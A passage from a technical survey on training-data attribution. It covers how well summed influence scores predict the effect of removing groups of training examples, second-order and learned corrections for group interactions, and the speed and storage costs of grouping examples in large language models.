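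The size of a rule's effect correlated with its coverage, the share of sentences it labelled, but not with its precision, the share of its labels that were correct. Koh and colleagues attribute this at least partly to class balance. Each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a positive rule with high coverage left fewer positive examples. The model then did worse on positive test sentences and better on negative ones. A single score over the whole test set would have partly hidden these changes because they offset each other.

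The other study used MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs in which the second sentence agrees with the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each of 380 crowdworkers wrote some of the second sentences. Across genres, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the effect of removing those examples. Paying workers by the number of examples they wrote would therefore have reflected their contributions poorly, at least for this model, which chose correctly among the three options only 50.4% of the time.

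The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples. Koh and colleagues report that removing all of them and retraining made overall test performance worse, but in their appendix they describe the same worker's examples as lowering performance on many genres. These findings are hard to reconcile, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. The pattern across genres is clearer. Removing one worker's examples tended to change performance in one direction on fiction, face-to-face conversation and texts about the September 11 attacks, and in the other direction on genres such as travel and government.

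### Sums of scores in neural networks

All these results are for convex models. Koh and colleagues left open whether the results hold for neural networks, where summing individual scores can mispredict the effect of removing a group because the scores are wrong, because the individual effects do not add up, or both.

*MAGIC* largely removes errors in the scores because it takes the exact derivative through the whole training run. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues applied the same method to small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Most other tests use approximate scores. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction datasets and tested four gradient-based methods. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data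 Attribution* (2025) tested a Hessian-free method and reported its best result after a wide search over settings. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores, alongside the EK-FAC result from Vary and colleagues.

| Source | Model and test | Scores added | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC* | Image classifier, random 1% removed | Exact | 0.96 |
| *MAGIC* | Gemma-2B fine-tuning, random 1% removed | Exact | 0.97 |
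| Lee and colleagues | 152-million-parameter model, 100 training steps | Exact | 0.86–0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86-million-parameter model, full run | Clipped to prevent overflow | 0.17–0.22 |
| Vary and colleagues | GPT-2 small fine-tuning, random halves | EK-FAC | 0.46 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuning, random subsets | Four gradient-based methods | 0.11–0.18 |
| *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* | Pythia-14M fine-tuning, random halves | Bayesian influence | 0.11 |

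The high scores show that adding up individual influences can predict the effect of removing a group in neural networks, when the influences are exact and the group is small and random. On the same 1% removals, earlier methods scored only 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B, so their errors came mainly from inaccurate individual influences rather than from adding them up. But *MAGIC* needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard procedures must be modified to do so.

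Long training runs are harder to handle. In the 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step the calculation went back, over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Lee and colleagues then limited this growth to keep the scores finite, but with 12 subsets per seed, the scores' correlation with retraining was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was −0.08 even with a 400-step window, but that test also used smaller batches, so window length may not be the only cause.

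Sun and colleagues also tried an alternative to adding. Their method learns a numerical representation of each example and gives more weight to group members strongly related to the test question. It scored 0.26 with this weighting and 0.20 with a plain average. Some of the gain may come from better representations, since the method learns the representations and the weighting together.

### Coherent groups in neural networks

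As explained above, random subsets are the easier test. Heo, Yun and colleagues (*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, 2026) instead built each group from one training example and its nearest neighbours, using the model's outputs to measure similarity. Most groups had 400 members. In six settings, including logistic regression, small neural networks and a larger image classifier, they retrained without each of 50 groups. The correlation between summed influence and the actual change in test loss ranged from strong on handwritten digits to nearly zero in the hardest settings. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores predicted the change about as well.

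Retraining noise probably lowered some of these correlations, but it cannot explain the whole shortfall. A second-order correction improved the correlation with the same retrained models by up to 0.67, so the plain sum missed effects that were present in those models. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* proves that, once the scores are fixed, a sum gives an example the same marginal contribution whatever else is in the training set. A sum therefore cannot represent a page that matters only when its duplicates are gone.

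Redundancy causes the opposite error when developers add data. Two near-duplicates may each look valuable, but the second adds little once the model has trained on the first, so the sum of their influences overstates their joint value. Heo and colleagues selected the 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples with the highest influence scores for each of seven tasks, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The average score was 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score was 19.4, compared with 46.8. Penalising overlap between the selected examples raised the average above that of random selection, which supports the view that redundancy was the main cause.

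A sum near zero is also ambiguous, because the members' effects may all be weak or may be strong but cancel out. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found in *Groups Don't Move as One* that the sum's error tended to be larger when the members' scores varied more. This variation could be a useful warning sign, since measuring it requires no retraining. However, they used random groups and measured error against a mathematical model of how the trained network would respond near its current parameters, not against retraining. The sum ranked groups accurately by that standard, and a correction for curvature mainly improved the predicted sizes of the effects.

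In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the training data included worked examples, single arithmetic facts, descriptions of procedures in words, and code. Worked examples and arithmetic facts were over-represented among the most helpful 5% of text blocks and also among the most harmful 5%, and their average scores were close to zero. But when Lee and colleagues continued training without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they instead removed the same amount of random data. Without the arithmetic facts, it solved 126.

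Adding up the scores is only one cause of this mismatch. The scores covered 100 training steps, while the removal experiment ran for eight passes over its data, and the worked examples had the same format as the test problems. Ranking the four families by their share of the most helpful blocks still gave the same order as ranking them by the loss after removal, but two rankings of four families would match by chance one time in 24.

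## What does a second-order correction add?

Adding up influence scores ignores how removing a group changes the curvature of the training loss. Basu, You and Feizi (2020) add a term for this change in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. In logistic regression, the term noticeably improves predictions of what removing a large or coherent group will do, but it barely helped in the one neural network they tried. Later methods learn how examples interact from the measured effects of many groups, instead of deriving the interaction from curvature.

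### Deriving the correction

Suppose the group $G$ is a fraction $p$ of the training set. Let $L$ be the average loss over the training set and $L_G$ the average loss over the group. At the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, let $H$ be the Hessian of $L$, and let $\bar g_G$ and $\bar H_G$ be the gradient and Hessian of $L_G$.

Basu and colleagues multiply the weight of every group member by $1+\varepsilon$ and, to keep the total weight constant, multiply the weight of every other example by $1 - \frac{p}{1-p}\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the group's share of the training data. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training. Setting $\varepsilon = -1$ removes the group and raises the weight of each remaining example to $1/(1-p)$. For example, if a fifth of the data is removed, each remaining example counts 1.25 times as much.

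Rescaling a loss does not move its minimum, so this renormalisation gives the same retrained model as deleting the group. But the parameters approach that model at a different rate as the weights change, so a linear estimate from the starting point gives a different answer.

At the new lowest point, the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

$$\Big(1-\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{1-p}\Big)\nabla L(\theta) + \frac{p\,\varepsilon}{1-p}\,\nabla L_G(\theta) = 0$$

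We next write the parameter change as a series in the reweighting parameter, $\theta - \hat\theta = \varepsilon\Delta_1 + \varepsilon^2\Delta_2 + \dots$, and approximate both gradients near $\hat\theta$. The full gradient is zero at $\hat\theta$, so it becomes $H(\theta-\hat\theta)$. The group's gradient becomes $\bar g_G + \bar H_G(\theta-\hat\theta)$. Both approximations drop third derivatives, so they treat the curvature as constant while the parameters move. This is exact for linear regression with squared error and approximate for logistic regression.

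Collecting the terms in $\varepsilon$ and then those in $\varepsilon^2$ gives

$$\Delta_1 = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,H^{-1}\bar g_G, \qquad \Delta_2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(I - H^{-1}\bar H_G\big)\,\Delta_1$$

The first term is the usual sum of influences divided by $1-p$. The second term compares the group's curvature with the average. If the two curvatures are equal, $H^{-1}\bar H_G$ is the identity matrix $I$ and this term is zero. This is true of the earlier model that learned the mean of its training values, so dividing by $1-p$ alone makes its estimate exact. For a single example, $\Delta_2$ is of order $1/n^2$ and can be ignored, but for a group it is of order $p^2$.

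Removing the group sets $\varepsilon$ to −1, which flips the sign of the first-order term but not of the second-order term, which is multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$. The predicted movement is $-\Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. The signs are easy to get wrong because the paper's main theorem gives the formula for increasing the group's weight, where both terms have a plus sign.

The correction improves only the estimate of how the parameters move. Basu and colleagues still use the query gradient to convert that movement into a change in test loss, which assumes that the loss changes linearly with the parameters. This assumption can add a separate error when removing a group changes the test loss a lot.

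### A regression with ten examples

Consider a regression with one parameter and ten training examples, whose average curvature is 1. Two of the examples form a group. Each has curvature 2, and their mean gradient is 1. The total curvature is 10, and removing the group leaves 6. All ten gradients sum to zero at the trained parameter, so the remaining eight sum to −2, and retraining moves the parameter by 2/6, or 0.333.

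With $p = 0.2$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 0.25. Then $\Delta_1 = -0.25$ and $\Delta_2 = 0.25 \times (1-2) \times (-0.25) = 0.0625$, so the second-order estimate is 0.3125. Using the formula for increasing the weight and flipping the sign of the total would give 0.1875, which is worse than the plain sum. The table also gives results for a group of four such examples.

| Estimate of the shift | Group of 2 | Group of 4 |
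|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of influences | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum divided by $1-p$ | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| Second-order | 0.3125 | 1.11 |
| Exact, by retraining | 0.333 | 2 |

For the group of four, the second-order estimate is nearly three times the plain sum but only 56% of the true shift, because the full series converges slowly. In this example, each term is a quarter of the one before it for the group of two, and two thirds for the group of four. Stopping after two terms therefore leaves out 6% of the shift for the group of two and 44% for the group of four. The Newton approximation takes more computation, but it includes every term and is exact here.

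The correction can also make an estimate worse. Suppose six of the ten examples have a mean gradient of 1 and almost no curvature. Removing them leaves the total curvature at about 10, so the true shift is about 0.6, which the plain sum also gives. Dividing by $1-p$ raises the estimate to 1.5, and the second-order term lowers it by 2.25, to −0.75, which has the wrong sign. The sign can be wrong only when the group is more than half of the data and has unusually little curvature.

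### Where the correction helped

Basu and colleagues tested the formula on logistic regression by retraining the model without each group. They used a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points with five features and MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The groups ranged from 1.6% to 60% of the training data. For each group size they calculated the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and actual effects follow a straight line. Most of the experiments used a single test example that the model had misclassified, so they provide little evidence of how much the benefit varies between test examples.

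When random groups were removed, the benefit of the second-order correction depended mostly on group size. On the synthetic data, the second-order estimates stayed fairly close to the truth even after 60% of the points were removed, while the first-order estimates were far off. On MNIST, when more than 36% of the images were removed, the correction almost always improved the correlation with the true values by more than 40%. For small random groups, the improvement was slight.

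The second-order term helped with coherent groups even when they were small. Basu and colleagues tested groups of 100 to 3,500 images of a single digit, and the term improved the correlation by at least 15% at every size. This result is more useful for attribution, since websites and datasets are much more like a single class than like a random sample.

These gains must come from comparing curvatures, because dividing by $1-p$ multiplies the estimates for all groups of the same size by the same number, which cannot change their correlation with the truth. The large gains for random groups are therefore a little surprising, since a random half of a dataset should have close to average curvature. A possible explanation is that logistic regression on images has thousands of weights, some of which are constrained by only a few images.

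The extra term takes fairly little computation. Basu and colleagues solve for the product of the inverse Hessian and the group's summed gradient, which avoids computing the inverse itself. They then multiply the result by the group's Hessian and solve once more. On MNIST, with up to 20% of the data removed, this procedure took 28.2 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 for the first-order estimate. Unlike a sum of stored scores, however, the correction needs a new calculation for every group.

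The second-order correction helped only marginally when Basu and colleagues tested it on a neural network. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST and removed between 10% and 50% of the data. The first- and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. Basu and colleagues suggest that removing so much data changes the network's parameters too much for any estimate based on the loss near their current values to be accurate. The second-order correction that Heo and colleagues tested improved predictions for neural networks, in some cases greatly, but most of their groups had only 400 members.

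### Finding the most influential group

An auditor may want to know which 1,000 training examples together contributed most to an output. If a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, the answer is the 1,000 examples with the highest individual scores. With a second-order term, those examples may not be the most influential group, because each example's contribution depends on what else is in the group.

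In the ten-example regression, ranking examples by individual influence misses the pair whose removal would raise the parameter most. Three candidates, A, B and C, have gradients of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and curvatures of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The ranking selects A and B, and removing them raises the parameter by 2.3/9, or 0.26. Removing A and C raises it by 2.2/6.5, or 0.34. C has the lowest individual score, but its high curvature limits how far the parameter moves, so removing C increases the effect of removing A.

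Basu and colleagues write the search as a quadratic optimisation problem. Let $w_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the group and 0 otherwise. The task is to maximise

$$c_1\, w^\top a + c_2\, w^\top B\, w$$

with at most $k$ examples in the group. The vector $a$ contains the individual scores. Each entry $B_{ij}$ measures how the curvature of example $i$ changes the effect of removing example $j$. The constant $c_1$ is proportional to $1-2p$, so the individual scores count for less as the group grows and drop out entirely when it reaches half of the data. Checking every possible group is infeasible, so Basu and colleagues let the weights take fractional values, limit their total size and improve them by gradient steps.

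Basu and colleagues tried this on 20,000 synthetic points, with groups of 10% to 30% of the data. The optimised groups had higher estimated influence than groups of top-scoring examples, especially when the groups were large. However, they measured influence with the same second-order formula they had optimised. They did not retrain without the selected groups, so the experiment shows that the search increases estimated influence, but not that it finds groups with larger real effects.

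### Learning group effects from measurements

Another approach is to measure the effects of many groups and train a model to predict them. Sun and colleagues do this with AirRep, the method mentioned earlier that learns a numerical representation of each example. It begins with GTE-Small, a text-embedding model with 30 million parameters that converts a text into a list of 384 numbers, or a vector. The influence of one training example on a test question is the dot product of their vectors, $s_i$. For a group $S$, AirRep takes a weighted average:

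$$f(x,S) = \sum_{i\in S} \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{|s_j|}}$$

This weighting is called attention pooling. If three members have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their plain average is 0.67 and their weighted average is 1.57. The weighting suits cases where a few relevant examples produce most of the effect and the rest add noise.

To get training data for AirRep, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters separately on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples, and recorded each model's loss on held-out questions. They then trained AirRep to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a question. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger measured difference in loss, and ignored pairs whose difference was so small that it might be noise. Producing the measurements took about 20 hours on eight A100 processors, and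 training AirRep took another five hours on an eight-processor machine.

The table compares its linear datamodeling scores with those of the original embedding model and of LoGra, an influence-function method that compresses gradients. LoGra had the highest average among the gradient-based methods.

| Test dataset | GTE-Small, before training | LoGra | AirRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (66 language tasks) | 0.009 | 0.198 | 0.211 |
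| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.017 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| Tulu (12 instruction datasets) | 0.011 | 0.149 | 0.151 |
| SafeRLHF (safe and harmful answers) | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.461 |
| Average | 0.077 | 0.185 | 0.262 |

AirRep's lead comes almost entirely from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. On SafeRLHF, the untrained embedding model already did as well as LoGra, so text similarity must be unusually informative there. Training the encoder produced about two thirds of AirRep's gain over GTE-Small, and attention pooling produced the rest. Applying the same pooling to the untrained embeddings or to LoGra's scores gave only marginal gains. A better rule for combining scores therefore seems to help only when the scores are trained to work with it.

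Sun and colleagues relate the pooling to Basu and colleagues' formula. Approximating the group's Hessian with its members' gradients also turns the second-order term into a weighted sum, with more weight on examples whose gradients align with the group's total gradient. But AirRep's weights depend on how strongly each example relates to the test question. Two groups with the same list of scores $s_i$ get the same estimate, even if one contains 1,000 copies of a page and the other 1,000 different pages. The pooling therefore cannot represent redundancy, a major cause of error in plain sums.

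Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast as LoGra and stores 384 numbers for each instead of 18,432. The encoder trained on the 500-million-parameter model also ranked subsets for models of up to 7 billion parameters about as well as the best gradient-based methods. If AirRep has to be trained anew for each task, Sun and colleagues calculate that it uses less total compute than LoGra after about 475,000 examples. This figure compares a version of AirRep with less training to a smaller version of LoGra, whose average score was only 0.138. The linear datamodeling scores come from random subsets, and all the tests used fine-tuning, so it remains unclear how well AirRep would predict the effect of removing a website from pretraining data.

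### Choosing pretraining data as a group

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, apply learned group effects to pretraining. They found that the set of examples with the highest individual influence diverges from the best set chosen jointly after only about a hundred examples, fewer than a single training batch usually contains. Their method, Group-MATES, learns from pairs. It trains the current model on one example and then on another, and records how much the loss falls on 128 reference questions. After 80,000 such measurements, it fits an encoder that predicts the joint influence of examples 1 and 2 as

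$$I_1 + \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{\mathrm{sim}(h_1,h_2)}{\beta}\Big) I_2$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the examples' vectors, $I_1$ and $I_2$ are their individual influences computed from those vectors, and sim is a similarity between −1 and 1. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 1 and change during training. Unlike AirRep's pooling, this formula represents redundancy. At the starting values, a second example with the same vector as the first adds nothing, an unrelated one adds its full influence, and one with the opposite vector adds twice its influence.

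Most random pairs of web pages hardly interact. Group-MATES therefore uses the first version of its encoder to find examples with extreme predicted influence and pairs them with very similar or very dissimilar examples. It then measures those pairs too and retrains the encoder. This round raised the best rank correlation with measured influence by about 0.2. To choose pretraining data, the method divides the corpus into 10,000 clusters and adds examples one at a time, using their predicted interactions with examples already chosen from the same cluster. It ignores interactions between clusters, where similarities were mostly close to zero.

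On 22 benchmark tasks, a 412-million-parameter model trained on the selected data scored 0.235, compared with 0.214 for random selection and 0.223 for MATES, an earlier method that scores examples individually. With 1.4 billion parameters, the scores were 0.307, 0.295 and 0.303, respectively. The 0.004 lead over MATES at the larger size could be run-to-run noise, and Yu and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between seeds. Selection used 12.2% of the total computation for the smaller model and 6.7% for the larger one.

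*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025), the final version of the paper, adds a 3-billion-parameter setting and collects its measurements along sampled training runs. It reports relative gains of 3.5% to 9.4% over random selection, nearly twice those of the best individual methods. Models trained on the selected data also reached a given level of performance with up to 1.75 times fewer tokens.

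Only part of this gain comes from modelling groups. In the first version's smaller setting, removing the similarity term lowered the score from 0.235 to 0.227, which left about 64% of the advantage over random selection. But there may be room for a better model of interactions. In a test on the last 100 steps of training, choosing data by directly measured group influence gave nearly twice the gain of choosing it by individual influence. Group-MATES achieved only part of that improvement.

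Group-MATES's main weakness is predicting when two examples reinforce each other. It identified some of these pairs, such as a problem that requires a greatest common divisor paired with a text that defines the term. But it often missed the strongest cases of reinforcement, even though it predicted redundancy well. This may be partly because its formula represents reinforcement as negative similarity, but also calculates each example's individual influence as a fixed linear function of that example's vector. Two examples with exactly opposite vectors must therefore have individual influences of opposite sign, so the formula cannot assign the strongest reinforcement to two helpful examples.

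AirRep and Group-MATES both start from pretrained text-embedding models. *BLISS* (2026) objects that when a selector is built on an outside model, it is hard to separate the gain due to the selection method from the gain due to that model. It avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch to imitate how a larger one learns. The objection applies to Group-MATES's total gain over random selection, but not to the part of the gain lost when the similarity term was removed, since the versions with and without the term started from the same encoder.

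## How much computation does grouping save, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Second-order corrections make group estimates more accurate but slower. Ley and colleagues instead group examples to make attribution faster, by up to 10 to 50 times in their tests on small models. Grouping preserved accuracy when they used the scores to choose large amounts of data to remove, but often reduced it when they used them to find individual mislabelled examples. Faster software for scoring single examples has since removed much of the reason to group for speed alone.

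### One gradient for each group

Adding up individual scores saves no computation, because someone has to compute every member's score first. Ley and colleagues' method, Generalized Group Data Attribution, skips the individual scores:

1. Divide the $n$ training examples into $k$ groups that do not overlap.
2. Choose a property $g$, compute its gradient and multiply it by the inverse Hessian.
3. For each group, add up the members' losses and compute the gradient of the total in one pass through the model.
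4. Take the dot product of the results of steps 2 and 3.

Computing a group's influence from its combined gradient gives the same first-order result, apart from a constant factor, as adding up its members' individual scores. If the Hessian is unchanged, grouping adds no error to the group's score and loses only the individual scores. The behaviour being attributed can be measured over the whole test set, so one query gradient replaces thousands. However, this measure has to change smoothly with the parameters, so researchers usually use average test loss instead of accuracy.

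TracIn and TRAK fit the same template. TracIn replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of gradients at each checkpoint. TRAK replaces it with an approximation to the Fisher matrix, built by summing the outer product of each example's compressed gradient with itself. TRAK also trains several models on random subsets of the data and combines their scores.

Grouping changes the Fisher matrix, because Ley and colleagues build it from group gradients. They expect the error to be small when the gradients within a group point the same way. But even $m$ identical gradients contribute $m^2$ times one example's term to the new matrix, compared with $m$ times in the original. This merely rescales the matrix if all groups are the same size, but it gives large groups too much weight if sizes vary.

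### Why the saving levels off

Grouping saves time because a graphics processor handles many examples in parallel, and a single small example leaves most of it idle. Ley and colleagues found that computing one gradient for a whole batch took about as long as computing one for a single example. Grouping does not reduce the arithmetic needed to pass the training data through the model.

Larger groups reduce the number of passes only while each group fits in memory. Let $b$ be the largest batch that fits. Scoring $n$ examples one at a time takes $n$ passes, and scoring them in groups of $m$ takes $n/m$ passes as long as $m$ is at most $b$. A larger group has to be split into several batches, so the total stays at about $n/b$. For example, if 512 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images fit in a batch, groups of 64 need 782 passes and groups of 512 need 98. Groups of 1,024 need two batches each, so the total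 is still 98 passes.

The measured times level off in a similar way. On QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, groups of four cut TracIn's time from 1,743 seconds to 427, but going from groups of 64 to groups of 256 cut it only from 136 to 119. Other steps can also limit the saving. LiSSA took 835 seconds for single CIFAR-10 images and 447 for groups of 256, because grouping does not speed up the repeated approximation it uses to estimate the product with the inverse Hessian.

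The limit is lower for large language models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fitted 128 sequences of 512 tokens on each processor with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but only four with a 110-billion-parameter model. A long text also gives the processor more parallel work than a small image does, so combining texts should save less time.

### Which examples to put together

Users can choose how to group the data if they only want to save time, but a question about websites or datasets already determines the groups. Ley and colleagues compared random groups with groups made by k-means clustering, which assigns each example to the cluster with the nearest average. They ran k-means separately on raw features, the trained model's internal representations, and gradients.

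The gradient clusters use the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations just before the classification layer, not the full parameter gradient. In a standard classifier, this gradient depends only on the final layer's weights, the model's predicted probabilities and the label. Two images therefore fall in the same cluster when the model makes a similar error on them, even if they look different.

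Ley and colleagues tested the groups by removing the highest-scoring 20% of the training data and retraining. Removing gradient clusters lowered test accuracy the most, so they were best at finding important data. The most important random groups of 64 contained a roughly even mix of helpful and harmful examples, whose scores largely cancelled out. The most important gradient cluster of 64 contained only helpful examples. On CIFAR-10, gradient clusters of 4, 16 and 64 did about as well as scoring examples individually.

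Choi and colleagues found a similar mixture when they split random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters. The two clusters usually had unrelated effects on the ten digit classes, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03.

Clustering also takes time. Activation gradients take much less computation than parameter gradients, but the model still has to process every example, and Ley and colleagues do not say whether their running times include this step. The choice of distance can greatly affect speed. Choi and colleagues needed 59.4 seconds to split 1% of the digits into two clusters when they adjusted distances for curvature, and 0.277 seconds when they used ordinary distances between gradients. The clusters based on ordinary distances gave almost identical accuracy in their later corrections.

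### What happened when grouped scores guided pruning

In the pruning tests, Ley and colleagues removed the data with the lowest scores and retrained. A good method should leave accuracy high. The table gives accuracy after they removed 75% of the training data, and the time needed to compute the scores. Groups had 256 members for HELOC, a set of credit applications, and 1,024 for the other datasets.

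| Dataset and method | Accuracy, single scores (%) | Accuracy, grouped scores (%) | Time, single (seconds) | Time, grouped (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 74.4 | 87.5 | 492 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, influence with Fisher matrix | 86.9 | 87.6 | 469 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, influence with LiSSA | 83.4 | 87.5 | 827 | 443 |
| MNIST, TracIn | 85.8 | 96.1 | 311 | 6.6 |
| QNLI, influence with Fisher matrix | 75.2 | 82.7 | 2,191 | 115 |
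| HELOC, TracIn with logistic regression | 47.9 | 71.6 | 6.2 | 0.09 |

Grouping can help here because averaging cancels some of the random error in individual scores. A large group is also likely to contain varied examples, whereas the highest-scoring individual examples may all teach the same thing, as in the instruction-tuning experiment described earlier.

However, the large gains from grouping mostly reflect how poorly the individual scores performed. With the Fisher matrix, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.7 points. On HELOC, which has two classes, pruning by individual TracIn scores left the model less accurate than random guessing. Ley and colleagues also computed TracIn from the final checkpoint alone, which leaves out the sum over training that is central to the method.

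With grouping, three different attribution methods gave suspiciously similar accuracies on CIFAR-10, within 0.1 points of each other whether 25% or 50% of the data was removed. Either the methods chose nearly the same groups, or the choice of groups hardly mattered. The pruning tables do not include random removal, which would have distinguished these explanations. If random pruning also left an accuracy of about 87.5%, the attribution scores would have contributed nothing, and grouping would have helped only by limiting the damage from a bad ranking.

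### Why finding bad labels is harder

Ley and colleagues also changed some training labels at random, then tried to find the changed labels by checking the lowest-scoring data first. They measured success by the area under a curve that plots the share of bad labels found against the share of data checked. Checking in random order gives an area of about 0.5.

| Group size | MNIST, TracIn | CIFAR-10, TracIn | QNLI, influence with Fisher matrix |
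|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 (208 s) | 0.700 (558 s) | 0.667 (2,207 s) |
| 4 | 0.646 (56 s) | 0.702 (172 s) | 0.695 (493 s) |
| 16 | 0.650 (18 s) | 0.704 (59 s) | 0.684 (187 s) |
| 64 | 0.642 (8 s) | 0.705 (32 s) | 0.605 (145 s) |
| 256 | 0.529 (6 s) | 0.707 (24 s) | 0.508 (135 s) |

On MNIST, groups of 64 worked as well as single images and took about a twenty-fifth of the time. Groups of 256 were little better than random checking and saved only another two and a half seconds. On QNLI, performance had already fallen with groups of 64.

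Every member of a group gets the same score, so the method cannot pick out one bad label in a group of good ones. Suppose 100 images of the digit 7 are mislabelled as 1, and their gradients are similar. A cluster of 64 could consist entirely of these images. A cluster of 256 would include at least 156 others, and an inspector would have to check all 256. Mixed groups are less of a problem for pruning, because removing some good examples does little harm when similar ones remain.

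Small groups can improve detection, as they did on QNLI, probably because averaging reduces noise while the clusters are still mostly pure. On CIFAR-10, performance did not fall even with groups of 256, so there is no single group size at which detection fails.

TRAK's results are weak evidence of how grouping affects accuracy, because the method barely worked on single examples and so had almost no accuracy to lose. Its scores stayed between 0.48 and 0.55 on all four datasets at every group size, including single examples. Ley and colleagues suggest that ten models were too few. They also compressed gradients to between 16 and 64 numbers, which may have discarded too much information.

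### Faster scores for single examples

Ley and colleagues describe individual scoring as $n$ separate passes through the model. Scoring CIFAR-10 this way took them 492 seconds, or about 10 milliseconds per image, which is consistent with processing images one at a time. Newer software can compute individual gradients for a whole batch together, so part of the measured speed-up came from a slow baseline.

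The batched calculation works because an ordinary training pass already produces the necessary parts. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

where $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The software records both for each example before training adds the examples together. It can also calculate the dot product of two gradients directly from these parts, without building either gradient. The dattri-LLM library estimates which route needs less arithmetic for each layer and chooses accordingly. Short texts and wide layers favour using the parts directly.

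Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the best competing library. With four H200 processors, it scored 5.6 sequences a second for a 110-billion-parameter model using EK-FAC, and 83.9 a second for a 7-billion-parameter model. At the smaller model's rate, one query over the 160 billion tokens of English C4 would take about 43 days. Grouping would not avoid most of this computation, because every token would still have to pass through the model.

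Storage used to be a greater obstacle. One full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, as Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) point out in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. Their method keeps the directions that matter most for influence scores, then stores only the sign of each coordinate and one scale per layer, which takes less than 16 kilobytes per example. On models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it reproduced uncompressed influence rankings about as well as other compression methods that used over 100 times as much storage. At 16 kilobytes each, gradients for all 365 million C4 passages would take about 5.8 terabytes, compared with 5.8 million terabytes for uncompressed gradients of the 8-billion-parameter model.

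Loading stored gradients can take longer than the calculation itself. In one test in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), LoGra took 211 seconds to score 233,000 examples against 1,000 queries, and 96% of that time was spent loading data. Li and colleagues store each layer's compressed gradient matrix as the product of two vectors, so a 32-by-32 matrix takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives this saving as its reason for adopting the same format. In Li and colleagues' test, the format cut the time to 11 seconds, and an approximation to the Hessian that needs less computation cut it to 7. They also applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

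Other systems avoid storing or computing most of the gradient. If the user chooses the queries in advance, *Bergson* (2026), a library by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, can process training texts in a stream and keep only their scores. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) uses only the model's output layer and finds that much of the influence signal is concentrated there.

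Attribution scores that take little computation can be inaccurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and used 400 retrained models to compare four attribution methods. *MAGIC* had a linear datamodeling score of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates *MAGIC*'s calculation from a few checkpoints, scored 0.39, and EK-FAC scored 0.26. TrackStar, the compressed-gradient method that Chang and colleagues developed for pretraining data, scored 0.18. The choice of method therefore affects accuracy far more than moderate grouping did in most of Ley and colleagues' tests.

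### Where grouping still saves computation

Storing a gradient for every page also lets an auditor change the grouping later. Because first-order scores add up, the auditor can sum page scores by website and later by topic. An auditor who stored only one gradient per website would have to process the corpus again to score topics.

If the groups won't change, summing each group's gradients in advance reduces the work each query takes. If websites averaged 100 pages, a store with one gradient per site would be 100 times smaller than a store with one per page, and correspondingly faster to load. Building the store still requires processing every page once.

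Grouping can also save computation when estimating the effects of many overlapping subsets. For a single property, one product with the inverse Hessian is enough for every subset, but to find how each subset changes all the parameters, the usual method needs a new calculation per subset. In *Clustered Influence Functions*, Badó and Fenech (2026) calculate this change once for each cluster of examples with similar gradients. They then estimate a subset's effect by adding up the stored results, weighted by how many of the subset's members belong to each cluster.

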